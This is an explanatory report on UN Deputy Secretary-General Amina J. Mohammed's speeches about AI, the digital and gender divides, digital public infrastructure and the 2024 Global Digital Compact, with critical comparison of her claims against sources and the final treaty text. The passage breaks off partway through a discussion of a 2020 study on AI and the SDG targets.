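# Amina J. Mohammed on AI Governance and the Global Digital Compact

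## Mohammed's office and early warnings about the digital divide, 2017–2022

Amina J. Mohammed is a Nigerian and British diplomat and the Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations, its second-highest post. Secretary-General António Guterres announced her selection in January 2017, and she took office that February. Since 2018 she has also chaired the United Nations Sustainable Development Group, in which the UN's funds, agencies and departments coordinate their development work. AI is a small part of her job. Her statements on it matter because they show how the official who coordinates the UN's work in poorer countries understands a technology built by companies in a few richer ones. She made them while the UN itself was beginning to work on AI, which led in 2024 to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement among member states on digital cooperation and AI.

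### Career and powers

Mohammed came to technology through development planning. From 2002 to 2005 she coordinated a task force on gender and education for the UN Millennium Project, and from 2005 she coordinated the use of Nigeria's debt relief for the Millennium Development Goals, the anti-poverty targets that ran until 2015. According to the United Nations' profile *Amina J. Mohammed*, she joined the UN in 2012 as special adviser to Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, and led the process that produced the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Member states adopted the 17 goals and their 169 targets in 2015, to be met by 2030. She then served as Nigeria's environment minister before taking up her present post.

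That history largely explains why Mohammed nearly always judges a technology by what it does for the SDGs. In April 2017, she reminded an audience that SDG target 9.c called for universal and affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020 (*‘Connect the Unconnected’, Deputy Secretary-General Tells Digital Technology Panel*).

The General Assembly created the post of Deputy Secretary-General in December 1997. Its resolution, *Renewing the United Nations* (1998), lists five responsibilities, all delegated by the Secretary-General: helping to manage the Secretariat, standing in when the Secretary-General is away, keeping UN programmes coherent and raising the organisation's profile in economic and social affairs, representing the Secretary-General at conferences, and taking on other assignments. The list does not include making rules or voting, which belong to member states.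 Guterres gave his deputy the job of coordinating the UN's development work, as Global Issues noted in *Mohammed's leadership key to ‘keeping the SDGs alive’* (2022), when he reappointed her for five more years. The deputy's term cannot outlast the Secretary-General's, so hers ends with Guterres's in December 2026. In practice, Mohammed can convene governments and agencies, coordinate the agencies' work, and speak, but she cannot oblige a government or a company to do anything about AI.

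Even Mohammed's speeches are only partly personal. A United Nations vacancy notice for a speechwriter describes a single unit in the Secretary-General's executive office that writes for both the Secretary-General and the deputy, in line with the Secretary-General's vision. Guterres (2019), in *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, warned of diminished privacy, wider income inequality and less access to work, three months after Mohammed had raised the same worries in Barcelona. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* sets the goal of using new technologies for the SDGs while keeping them in line with the UN Charter and human rights, and most of her speeches share this frame. Her prepared texts are therefore better evidence of what the UN was ready to say in public than of what she privately thinks.

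In October 2017 Mohammed shared a UN platform with Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, and asked what the UN could do for people who have no internet or electricity. According to UN News' *At UN, robot Sophia joins meeting on artificial intelligence and sustainable development* (2017), the robot answered with the novelist William Gibson's line about a future that is here but unevenly distributed. The answer drew loud applause. The exchange looked spontaneous but was scheduled. ECOSOC's programme, *The future of everything* (2017), lists it for 10:15, straight after Mohammed's opening remarks. She made the same point at more length in those remarks, which the UN published as *Deputy Secretary-General Urges Public-Private Leveraging of Technology*. Mohammed said that badly managed technology would deepen existing inequalities, that it was no "silver bullet", and that people rather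 than machines should determine its influence on society.

### The digital divide and the AI divide

The *digital divide* is the gap between people and countries with internet access, devices and digital skills and those without. It was Mohammed's main technology theme from the start. In the April 2017 speech, she said that 3.9 billion people had no internet access, and in a 2018 address in Geneva, *Advancing Technologies Are Key to Unlocking Inclusive, Resilient, Sustainable Future for All*, she singled out the gap between women and men.

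The *AI divide* is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and other means of building or using AI. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, groups the needs of developing countries under infrastructure, data and skills, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. A student with a phone and an affordable data plan is on the right side of the digital divide, but can still be on the wrong side of the AI divide if their country has no large data centre and few datasets in its own languages.

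AI use differs more sharply between rich and poor countries than internet use does. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* found that two in three people in some high-income economies use AI tools, compared with close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries. It also found that nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI users live in developing countries, which are home to most of the world's people. Mohammed's early speeches do not use the term "AI divide", but they contain parts of the idea.

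### Barcelona, February 2019

In February 2019 Mohammed gave a keynote at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade fair. The UN published it as *Deputy Secretary-General Stresses Need to Balance Greater Public Good against Privacy Rights*. Mohammed began with benefits such as precision farming and AI-aided medical diagnosis, then explained why they were not guaranteed. Women's internet use was 12 per cent below men's, and 33 per cent below in the least developed countries. Women founders could expect $2 of venture capital for every $98 that went to start-ups founded by men. Self-driving vehicles might put drivers out of work, and Mohammed questioned whether coding or e-commerce would absorb them. Surveillance combined with AI could help the police, but it could equally help a government persecute dissenters.

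Mohammed warned that if governments and companies neglected these trends, technology might bring convenience to many in societies that are "more polarized, less democratic and with widening inequalities". Newspapers picked up the warning. Inequality follows from who has access and who loses work. Connecting everyone would do little to reduce the threat to democracy, which comes from disinformation and surveillance that can reach people because they are online.

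Mohammed proposed work in four areas:

- cooperation on standards and norms through decentralised networks, with industry in a prominent seat
- high-quality networks for the poorest people and countries
- schooling that covers coding, ethics and how to spot deepfakes and AI-generated writing
- more reflection across disciplines, including on what screens do to children

Experts at the fair doubted how practical this was. Root (2019), in *Digital threats, the divide, and how to tackle them*, quoted Sonia Jorge of the Alliance for Affordable Internet, who said that countries lack leaders who carry out policy and complained of hype about new technology "when the basics are not even taken care of". Roger Taylor, chair of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, thought it unrealistic to expect citizens to study every problem that policymakers worry about, and preferred that systems explain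 their decisions to people as they use them. The keynote's partial answer is that policy is still necessary even when it is difficult to make. That is true, but it does not address Jorge's point, and Mohammed did not say who would pay for the networks.

According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *UN deputy secretary general* (2019), Mohammed ended her Barcelona speech by asking the women in the room to stand and remarking on how few there were. Neither the request nor the remark appears in the UN's text, so she seems to have added them herself.

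### AI and the goals, 2019–2020

In Barcelona AI had been one topic among many, but Mohammed later gave a whole speech on it at a UN event that Google helped to stage. The speech was apparently in September 2019, since she spoke of having less than 11 years until 2030. The adapted text, AI for Good's *Advancing the global goals with artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a seed-planting drone, which can turn a subsistence farmer into an entrepreneur with a surplus to sell. A dozen of the same drones on a larger farm across the street could put hundreds of people out of work. The effect depends on who owns the drones, so Mohammed wanted anyone deploying AI to ask first "whom it is empowering". The UN would use AI in its own work, support digital public goods (open software, data and AI models that anyone may use), and help to develop legal and ethical frameworks.

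A year later, Mohammed sent a short video message to an event of the same name. The UN's library lists the message under 24 September 2020 as *Powerful Technologies Must Be Guided by Human Values, Solidarity, Intelligence* (2020). In *Deputy Secretary-General's video message*, Mohammed said the pandemic, which had by then killed nearly a million people, had shown that technology can soften a disaster, that many people lack access to it, that it can invade privacy, and that countries without their own technological and policy capacity fall behind. Mohammed said the same considerations apply to AI. It could speed up progress on many SDGs through better use of resources and better-informed decisions, but it could also perpetuate bias and inequality, or be used by people who set out to violate human rights.

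Mohammed's proposed remedy was dialogue among governments, companies and others, together with *capacity-building*, the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, institutions, data and equipment to do the work themselves. This was the closest she came in these years to describing an AI divide. She also pointed to Guterres's intention to set up an advisory body on global AI cooperation, which he did not appoint until 2023.

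Google was on the programme again, with two senior executives listed among the speakers in Digital Watch's *Accelerating progress towards the SDGs with AI* (2020). One of them agreed that companies cannot act alone. Google's presence is consistent with Mohammed's argument in Barcelona that nobody could set a direction for technology without involving industry, though it is in slight tension with asking whom AI empowers.

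### The General Assembly speech of April 2021

On 27 April 2021 Mohammed addressed a General Assembly debate on digital cooperation and connectivity. UN News' *Don't let the digital divide become ‘the new face of inequality’* (2021) took its headline from the best-known phrase. The full text, *With Almost Half of World's Population Still Offline*, contains the most complete argument of the period, which runs roughly as follows:

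1. Some 3.7 billion people, almost half the world, are offline. Most are women, and most live in developing countries.
2. As schooling, work and health care move online, being offline costs more. The pandemic made this plain.
3. So without decisive action the digital divide will become "the new face of inequality".
4. Meanwhile technology has become a leading source of tension between major powers, and companies are adapting to different national approaches to privacy, data and free expression.
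5. The divide makes this fragmentation worse, because global discussions tend to leave out the concerns of the global South.
6. No single country or company should steer the digital future, and this goes for managing AI too.
7. Therefore the world needs a "global townhall", and the UN has a key role in answering the fragmentation.

The claim that being offline is becoming more harmful is the strongest part, and it does not depend on the number of people offline going up. A clinic that takes bookings only through an app shuts out people who are offline whether there are four billion of them or one billion, and fewer institutions may keep paper forms as that number falls.

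The number of people offline has fallen a great deal from 3.7 billion. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in November 2026 that 2 billion people were offline and 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of the world, were online. The size of the drop is approximate because ITU revises its figures for earlier years as better data arrive. It recently cut its 2025 figure from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. Internet use is still closely tied to national income, with 93 per cent of people online in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries. Women are still the majority of people offline, at about 55 per cent when calculated from ITU's rates for each sex.

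About 97 per cent of people now live within reach of at least a 3G signal, so missing coverage can explain only about an eighth of the 2 billion people who are offline. Price is an obvious obstacle for the rest. The median mobile data plan in the least developed countries costs 6.1 per cent of national income per person, which is three times the usual affordability target. The date in target 9.c passed six years ago.

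The case for the UN as host is weaker. Even if no one country or company should steer the conversation, regional bodies or smaller groups of states could also host it, and Mohammed was speaking as deputy head of the organisation that stood to gain the role. The point about the global South is better support, because every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, whether or not it has a technology industry. But a town hall only provides a place to talk. Mohammed said that companies themselves were looking for minimum global norms on matters such as incitement and private data, but she did not say who would write them or what would happen to a company that ignored them. She also favoured decentralised networks over "heavy, slow, top-down approaches" when speaking to an industry audience in Barcelona, whereas she gave the UN a central role when speaking to governments.

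This 2021 speech already contains much of what Mohammed later said about AI: inequality is the main problem, poorer countries need a larger voice, companies must take part, and the UN is the place to meet. Mohammed also used a favourite term, "guard rails", but for digital transformation in general. By September 2023, Mohammed was applying it to AI itself, as Arab News reported in *AI needs ‘guardrails’* (2023).

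The 2021 speech, however, mentions AI only twice, once beside blockchain as an example of a promising technology and once to say that governments or companies alone cannot manage it. It does not mention capacity-building, which was in the 2020 message, or countries' unequal computing power. Mohammed did not propose a negotiated agreement on AI or a scientific body to assess it. The dangers she listed were exclusion and misuse, from hate speech to terrorism "in the wrong hands", and she did not discuss AI systems that act in ways their developers did not intend.

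## Gender bias, public digital systems and the call for guardrails, 2023

In March 2023 the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main intergovernmental body on women's rights, discussed technology and innovation. Mohammed spoke at its ministerial round table on 7 March and recorded a video message for International Women's Day. Neither scripted text uses the words "artificial intelligence", but in the round-table speech she explained how automated systems come to treat women worse, which she had not done in her earlier warnings about bias.

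### Four areas for action

In the speech, which the UN published as *While Transforming the World, Digital Technology ‘Can Only Do Half the Job’*, Mohammed asked for action in four areas:

1. **Access.** Women were 21 per cent less likely than men to be online, and 52 per cent less likely in the least developed countries. This cut them off from online education, banking and health care.
2. **Skills.** Women and girls were 25 per cent less likely to have basic digital skills, and women made up 28 per cent of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
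3. **Safety.** Online harassment keeps women, including politicians and journalists, out of political debate.
4. **Inclusive innovation.** Algorithms often learn from data that leave women out, so "discrimination is built in from the start".

The access figures are too high as worded. Devex's *Why gender equality in technology is more urgent than ever* (2024), an article sponsored by UN Women, reports that 63 per cent of women and 69 per cent of men were online in 2022, which makes women about 9 per cent less likely to be online. It also quotes Hélène Molinier, a UN Women adviser, as saying that men in the least developed countries were 52 per cent *more* likely than women to be online. At that ratio, if 25 in every 100 women are online, 38 in every 100 men are, so women are 34 per cent less likely to be online. Whoever drafted the speech seems to have reversed the comparison. The gap is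 still large, and 34 per cent is almost exactly the figure Mohammed had given in Barcelona four years earlier.

In *Deputy Secretary-General's video message on the occasion of the United Nations’ Observance*, Mohammed applies her 2021 warning about the digital divide to the gap between women and men. She repeats the calls for skills and safety, and also calls for funding for digital projects designed with women in mind.

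Mohammed's point about built-in discrimination was also the UN's line that week. The day before her speech, Guterres had opened the commission's session with a warning about "baked-in" gender discrimination, reported in the title of the United Nations' *Secretary-General Warns of 'Baked-in' Gender Discrimination in Technology* (2023).

### How bias enters an AI system

Mohammed's explanation was about data. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the University of California, Berkeley, describe three routes to gender bias, starting with data.

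An AI system learns patterns from past records. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 20 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone, so they leave fewer records, and medical researchers long left women out of trials. Even complete records can reflect past discrimination. Lenders once judged applicants partly by sex and marital status, which left women with thinner credit histories and lower limits. A system that learns from those limits will recommend low limits again, and more records of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern.

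Gender bias can also come from design choices. Gild, a hiring platform, ranked programmers partly by how much time they spent sharing and discussing code online. Women do more unpaid care work, so they have less time for this, and some use male identities online to avoid harassment. The measure therefore favored men, although Gild's developers never told the system to prefer them.

The third route is the make-up of the teams. Smith and Rustagi put women at 22 per cent of professionals in AI and data science, while UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* puts them at 30 per cent of people working in AI in 2023. A team with few women may be slower to notice a problem like Gild's. Mohammed's support for women entrepreneurs is relevant to this route, and she raised it again in September 2024 in a remark about male company leaders.

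Mohammed called for training data to be inclusive and diverse, "reflecting the society we want". Filling gaps in the data would not be enough, because even an accurate record of past lending reflects the society that exists. Developers would also have to correct the record or adjust what the system learns from it. Mohammed did not say who should decide how far to correct, and newer evidence suggests that this question matters.

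### The 133 systems and later evidence

UN officials supported such warnings particularly with a global analysis of 133 AI systems, which found gender bias in 44.2 per cent of them (UN Women, *International Women's Day spotlights massive costs to GDP and innovation*, 2023). A UN Women (2024) concept note added that 25.7 per cent showed both gender and racial bias. Mohammed's two March texts do not use the 44.2 per cent figure.

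The figure comes from Smith and Rustagi, who wrote that they analysed "around 133 *biased* systems" dating from 1988 onwards. They drew on *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a collection kept by their centre, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership. It gathers documented examples of bias from research and journalism, so it excludes systems with no known bias. They found that 59 of 133 systems already known to be biased were biased by gender, which does not show how common gender bias is in AI generally. The press release omitted the word "biased". UN Women was still citing the figure in 2026, ahead of that July's AI meetings in Geneva, as Down To Earth's *UN Women warns AI is reinforcing gender bias and online abuse* reported.

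About 70 per cent of the gender-biased systems in the collection gave women and non-binary people a worse service, such as voice recognition that is less accurate for women, and 61.5 per cent allocated resources or opportunities unfairly.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for bias in hiring. Each model played a hiring manager and decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview, using pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. The gender test covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs each, for real entry-level jobs in the United States. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, selected men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the 12 newer models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

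At the time of Mohammed's speech, a leading model showed the bias she described. Gao and colleagues think developers have since shifted it in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The researchers regard a tilt towards women as unfair too, since it also fails to treat equal applicants equally.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven older models separately how qualified a candidate was, whether they would hire the person, and what they would pay. The models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men, but most of them offered women less money, which a yes-or-no question about hiring would have missed. The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries, and instructions to be fair did not reliably shrink it.

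Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found significant gender and race discrimination in some systems, with Black men faring especially badly. In a study described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, models raised women's chances of advancing by 1.4 to 1.7 points and lowered Black men's by 1.4. The review of earlier work in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions.

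All this supports Mohammed's general claim that AI systems can discriminate without anyone intending it, but not the assumption that the bias always disadvantages women. Hiring is only one use of AI, and tests on American job advertisements reveal little about credit or health care in the countries that most concern her.

### SDG Digital and the Joint SDG Fund

On 17 September 2023, Mohammed opened SDG Digital, an event at UN headquarters the day before the SDG summit. Her tone was more hopeful. In *Used Responsibly, Digital Technologies Can Be Catalysts of Economic, Social, Societal Transformation*, she said that on current trends 575 million people would still be in extreme poverty in 2030, and called digital technologies "a key driver to put the SDGs back on track". The speech mentions AI once, as a way to track, manage and even predict public health crises. The UN labelled another copy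 of the text, *Deputy Secretary-General's remarks at the Opening of SDG Digital*, "as prepared for delivery".

The practical news was a new funding line, or "window", for digital transformation in the Joint SDG Fund, with the European Union as its first funder. The Fund exists because UN agencies tend to run separate projects in the same country, each with its own donors and paperwork. It works roughly like this:

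1. Donors pay into a common pot.
2. The resident coordinator, who leads the UN's team in a country, brings the government and several agencies together to design one joint programme.
3. The Fund's steering committee approves the money, and the agencies divide up the work.

The Fund gives high-impact programmes $2 million to $3 million, and they typically run for up to three years. Seed programmes get $200,000 to $250,000 to test an idea that might later attract more money. ITU co-leads the window's technical secretariat. Mohammed chairs the Fund's Strategic Advisory Group, so she also helps raise money for the window she was launching. In her speech, she asked donors to capitalise the Fund in full.

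By the end of 2025, the window had 22 programmes in over 20 countries, about a third of which were least developed or landlocked. The programmes had a total budget of $84.1 million, according to the Joint SDG Fund (2026). The Fund supplied $40.3 million of this, and UN agencies, governments and other partners supplied the rest. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that the EU had by then deposited $54.3 million for all of the Fund's work. Only Spain and Sweden had deposited more.

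The Fund reports that more than 5 million people benefited from better digital services in the first 18 months. That total puts a telehealth consultation and a trade tool on a basic phone in the same column, so the individual programmes are more informative:

- In Kyrgyzstan, people seeking a disability certificate used to travel to the capital and carry paper records between agencies. Officials handled over 24,000 cases through a single digital process in the first months, and all 27 relevant offices can now work remotely.
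- In Guatemala, putting four social programmes online raised registrations by 161 per cent.
- In Sri Lanka, a project on local records helped more than 3,600 people recover vital documents after Cyclone Ditwah in November 2025.
- In Rwanda, agencies built tools for small cross-border traders, most of them women, that work on basic phones.
- In Kenya, over 1,000 public servants have enrolled in a course on AI and digital transformation.

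Kyrgyzstan is the most convincing case because the change in what a person has to do is clear. The Guatemalan figure counts people who registered, some of whom may not have been paid. All the figures come from the Fund itself.

In her foreword to the same report, Mohammed writes that the Fund as a whole has unlocked over $8 billion from $395 million, a ratio of 1 to 20. Most of that is government bonds, chiefly Indonesia's, which investors expect Indonesia to repay. The Fund puts its return excluding bonds at about $4 for every $1. In the digital window, partners have added a little over $1 for every $1 from the Fund.

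Most of the programmes in the Joint SDG Fund's *Digital Transformation* list concern registries, health records, farming platforms and online services. They may narrow the digital divide, but they help with the AI divide mainly through training and better public data, since the list includes no programmes that supply computing power for AI.

### Digital public infrastructure and its safeguards

Much of what the window pays for is *digital public infrastructure*: shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which many public and private services can run. Suppose that a widow in a farming district qualifies for a monthly pension:

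1. She enrols in the national identity system, which stores her name, date of birth and fingerprints and gives her a number.
2. The welfare ministry uses the number to confirm her husband's death with the civil registry and her income with the tax office. She carries no papers between them.
3. The payment system sends the pension to an account on her phone, and she confirms receipt with a fingerprint.

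She saves several journeys, and it becomes harder for anyone else to collect her money. But she also risks being excluded. If field work has worn down her fingerprints, the system may refuse her when a local clerk would have recognised her, and if she has no birth certificate, she may never get past the first step. If the system does serve her well, she faces a risk of surveillance, because the number that connects her records for the ministry could also help a security service or a thief assemble a file on her.

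Officials can use AI to help decide who qualifies for aid. One system, first tested with Togo's government, analyses mobile phone data to find poor households and sends them cash. Early results suggest less fraud and waste, according to ImpactAlpha's *UNDP seeks to do more with less as SDG progress lags*. But a woman without a phone leaves no phone data, so the gender gap Mohammed described in her March speech could make women less likely than men to get help.

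The UN responded with the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework in September 2024. It came from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and from UNDP, which oversaw a year of consultation with governments, companies and civil society. United Nations University's *Safeguarding Digital Public Infrastructure* counts 13 risks and more than 300 recommendations, covering a system's life from design to use. Gill, Opp and Nordhaug (2025), in *Putting safeguards into action*, compare the approach to building a bridge, where engineers plan for safety before anyone crosses, and argue that fixing a finished system costs more. For the widow's pension, that would mean deciding before launch how she can prove who she is when the scanner fails, and which officials may see her records.

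Because the framework is not binding, it is better suited to preventing exclusion than surveillance. A government that shuts out pensioners by accident has reason to follow good advice, but one that wants to watch its citizens can ignore it. Even willing governments may struggle to work through 300 recommendations. In 2025, Gill and colleagues announced an "accelerator" to provide training, assessments and experts, alongside a campaign on digital public infrastructure that more than 26 countries had joined.

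UNDP's *UN Releases Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* (2024) quotes UNDP's head, Achim Steiner, and Gill, who describes the work as an effort to create "guardrails", but it does not quote Mohammed. Her closest statement is a general one she made at SDG Digital a year earlier, that digital technologies can transform societies "when used safely and responsibly".

### Guardrails and the UN's role

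Five days after SDG Digital, Mohammed joined a live panel on data and AI at UN headquarters. She said AI's potential benefits were enormous but "so is the dark side", as GZERO Media's *Staving off "the dark side" of artificial intelligence* reported. GZERO Media inferred from her remarks that, without thoughtful leadership, the world could waste a chance to close major social divides. Mohammed said that "where there is leadership, there's not much power," and that those with power were struggling to lead.

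At a press briefing on 26 September, Mohammed told Arab News that new technology was "of great concern to us". She said it had massive potential for the SDGs in health, industry, cities and education, but needed guardrails. She did not say what the guardrails should forbid. Her answers were unscripted but followed the pattern of her prepared speeches, with the benefit to the goals first and the need for limits second. This suggests that she, as well as her speechwriters, thinks about AI in terms of the SDGs.

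Mohammed was clearer about where to discuss guardrails. She told reporters that "everyone's saying" the place was the UN, and she called this good news for the organisation. She cited the 14 speakers who had raised AI in that month's General Assembly debate and the large numbers of experts at side meetings on it, some of which were held outside the UN. But 14 is a small share of the 193 member states, and mentioning AI at the UN does not mean a speaker agrees that the UN should handle it.

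At the same briefing, Mohammed said it was "disappointing" that Joe Biden was the only head of state from the Security Council's five permanent members to attend. She thought there might have been more tangible commitments on the SDGs if more of their leaders had been there.

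## The Global Digital Compact, 2024

In 2023 Mohammed said that countries should discuss guardrails for AI at the UN, but she did not say what they should agree on. The following year, member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact. Mohammed encouraged them, but she had no vote in the talks and did not run them.

### From policy brief to adoption

Guterres proposed a compact in 2021. In May 2023 he set out what it might contain in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). He wanted governments and companies to start joint research on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values. He asked states to consider creating a fund for research on AI's risks to humanity's survival, and banning uses of AI that human rights law could not justify. He also proposed an expert group, which he appointed later that year as the High-level Advisory Body on AI.

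The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Their first text, the "zero draft", was published on 1 April 2024 as the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). It omitted the policy brief's research effort, existential-risk fund and bans, but included a fund for sustainable development. States therefore began from a text closer to Mohammed's view of AI than the brief had been.

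The draft compact went through four revisions. Before the summit that was to adopt it, negotiators used a silence procedure, in which a text is accepted unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The disputed subjects included cross-border data flows and military uses of technology.

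On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future in New York, Russia proposed a late amendment barring the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, moved that the General Assembly take no action on it, as the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* reported. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. States then adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as an annex, without a vote.

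### "More ambition, not less"

Mohammed gave her main speech on the Compact on 7 May 2024, five weeks after the zero draft. She was opening a special meeting of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's main forum on development. The prepared text, the United Nations' *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, begins with what AI already does, such as saving energy and improving medical diagnosis. Mohammed then warned that AI could displace jobs, exploit gaps in global governance, and worsen bias and misinformation "on a monumental scale". She wanted both the makers and the users of AI systems to be accountable, and she set four conditions:

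- AI must be *equitable*. Countries need fair access to tools, good data and computing power, and the benefits must not all go to those "who are already way ahead".
- It must be *accessible*, which for Mohammed meant mainly skills: lifelong learning, retraining for workers and training for officials.
- It must be *ethical and transparent*. Today's models and datasets have bias "baked into them", so nobody can simply adopt them and hope that they will rescue the SDGs. The data must be more inclusive and the developers more diverse.
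- It must be *effectively governed*, with common standards, harmonised regulation and human rights at the core.

Mohammed welcomed the zero draft's urgency but said the Compact needed "more ambition, not less" and asked states to look beyond narrow national interests. ECOSOC's informal summary, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024), covers her points about benefits, risks and skills but omits this appeal to the negotiators.

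### What states agreed on AI

The adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, applies only outside the military domain. It has five objectives:

1. Close all digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs.
2. Widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible, equitable and interoperable ways of governing data.
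5. Enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

Most of the AI provisions are under the fifth objective, and they differ a good deal in strength. The firmest are the commitments to create two bodies, because anyone can check whether the bodies exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from many disciplines and a balance of regions, is to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to bring governments and others together alongside existing UN conferences. States left the details of both to later negotiations, led by one developed and one developing country. States also say they will promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, but they set no measure of success.

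States call on technical standards organisations to work together on interoperable standards, but these organisations are free to decline. To build capacity, states "encourage" partnerships that offer training, open models, training data and computing power, and say they will use existing UN channels to help developing countries with high-performance computing. A health ministry that wants to train a model in its own language can quote these passages to a donor, but the Compact does not provide a way to apply for support.

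In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised no money for AI capacity-building but asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for it and submit them to the General Assembly. He was to take into account the advisory body's idea of a Global Fund on AI.

### The speech and the text compared

The Compact covers the *equity* issues Mohammed raised but imposes few obligations. It mentions data and computing power but does not require any state to supply either. It also supports the technology transfer she had asked for "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse.

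*Accessibility* is the closest match. By 2030, states are to have national digital skills strategies, retraining for workers affected by automation, and targets for officials' digital skills.

On *ethics*, states commit to developing data standards that prevent and address bias, with regular audits, and call on companies to assess how their technology affects human rights. But the Compact does not require developers to show that a model is fair before releasing it, so it does little about the models that Mohammed said countries could not simply adopt.

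Mohammed had asked for harmonised regulation. The zero draft referred to harmonising norms and safety standards, but the goal in the final text is "interoperability and compatibility", which lets each country keep its own rules as long as they can work alongside other countries' rules.

Her request for more ambition largely failed where the zero draft had been most specific:

| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
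|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | No timetable and no mention of early warnings |
| Global Dialogue | Annual, with experts from government AI safety institutes among others | Alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency |
| Money for AI | A Global Fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Voluntary options for the General Assembly to consider |
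| Basic digital skills | 80 per cent of women and men | As many people as possible |
| UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | States commit to adhere to it | States take it into account |
| High-level review | Every two years, from the session starting in 2025 | One review, in the session starting in 2027 |

States strengthened other parts of the text. They added a principle on tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power, and references to AI's effects on jobs and the environment. They also called for the full and equal representation of all countries in AI governance. Developing countries gained a stronger claim to take part, which Mohammed had wanted since at least 2021, but states dropped the $100 million target.

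Her speech had little visible influence on the drafts. The first revision, released eight days after the speech, changed the dialogue into an annual "International Contact Group" and expanded the Panel's remit to include other emerging technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. The final Compact included neither change.

### The message to the China–Zambia meeting

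Days after the Compact's adoption, China and Zambia convened a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Mohammed said that a handful of powerful companies, and even fewer countries, held most of the world's AI capacity. She did not name the countries. Guterres's policy brief, citing UNCTAD's work from 2021, had said that the United States and China had half the world's largest data centres and 70 per cent of its AI talent.

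She also said the leaders of these companies "are exclusively men" and their algorithms risked reinforcing gender and geographic biases. Men ran OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic at the time. The claim is wrong if it covers the AI chipmaker AMD, which Lisa Su led, or if it counts co-founders such as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as leaders.

Mohammed's remedy was for countries to pool expertise and training data and to link AI centres on different continents. For example, a Zambian centre with recordings of a local language but no large computer could train a model on a partner's machines and share the recordings in return.

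Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact* uses genetic data to illustrate a known weakness of pooling. Public databases of gene sequences let anyone use their records anonymously. Drug companies patent products based on them, while the countries where the genetic material originated struggle to claim a share. Pooled training data could have the same problem, since those with the most computing power can do the most with it. Mohammed wanted to build capacity at the same time, which would reduce the problem, but she put no conditions on who could use the pool.

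She then listed three proposals from the advisory body's final report and said that many of the body's recommendations were now in the Compact. That is true of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which had been in the drafts since April. It is much less true of the three that she listed:

- An *AI Capacity Development Network* would connect AI centres and give developing countries expertise and training data. In the Compact, states only encourage partnerships of this kind.
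- A *Global Fund on AI for the SDGs* would pay for such work. It became one idea for the Secretary-General to consider.
- A *Global Data Framework* would help local AI industries to grow. Instead, states asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, which may suggest principles.

### "Nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs"

In the same message, Mohammed said that according to "recent studies" AI could help accelerate nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs. She named no study, but the figure matches one in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* by Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020). The paper found published evidence that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets that make up the SDGs, or 79 per cent.

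Targets are the specific aims under each of the 17 goals. Goal 1 is to end poverty, and target 1.1 concerns extreme poverty. The difference matters because Vinuesa and colleagues found both helpful and harmful effects under every goal, so a count by goals would show that AI could help with 100 per cent of the SDGs and also hinder 100 per cent of them. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, was a little more careful when he spoke of nearly 80 per cent of "the SDGs and their targets", as The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates AI* reported.

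The method was expert judgement, and the experts were the ten authors:

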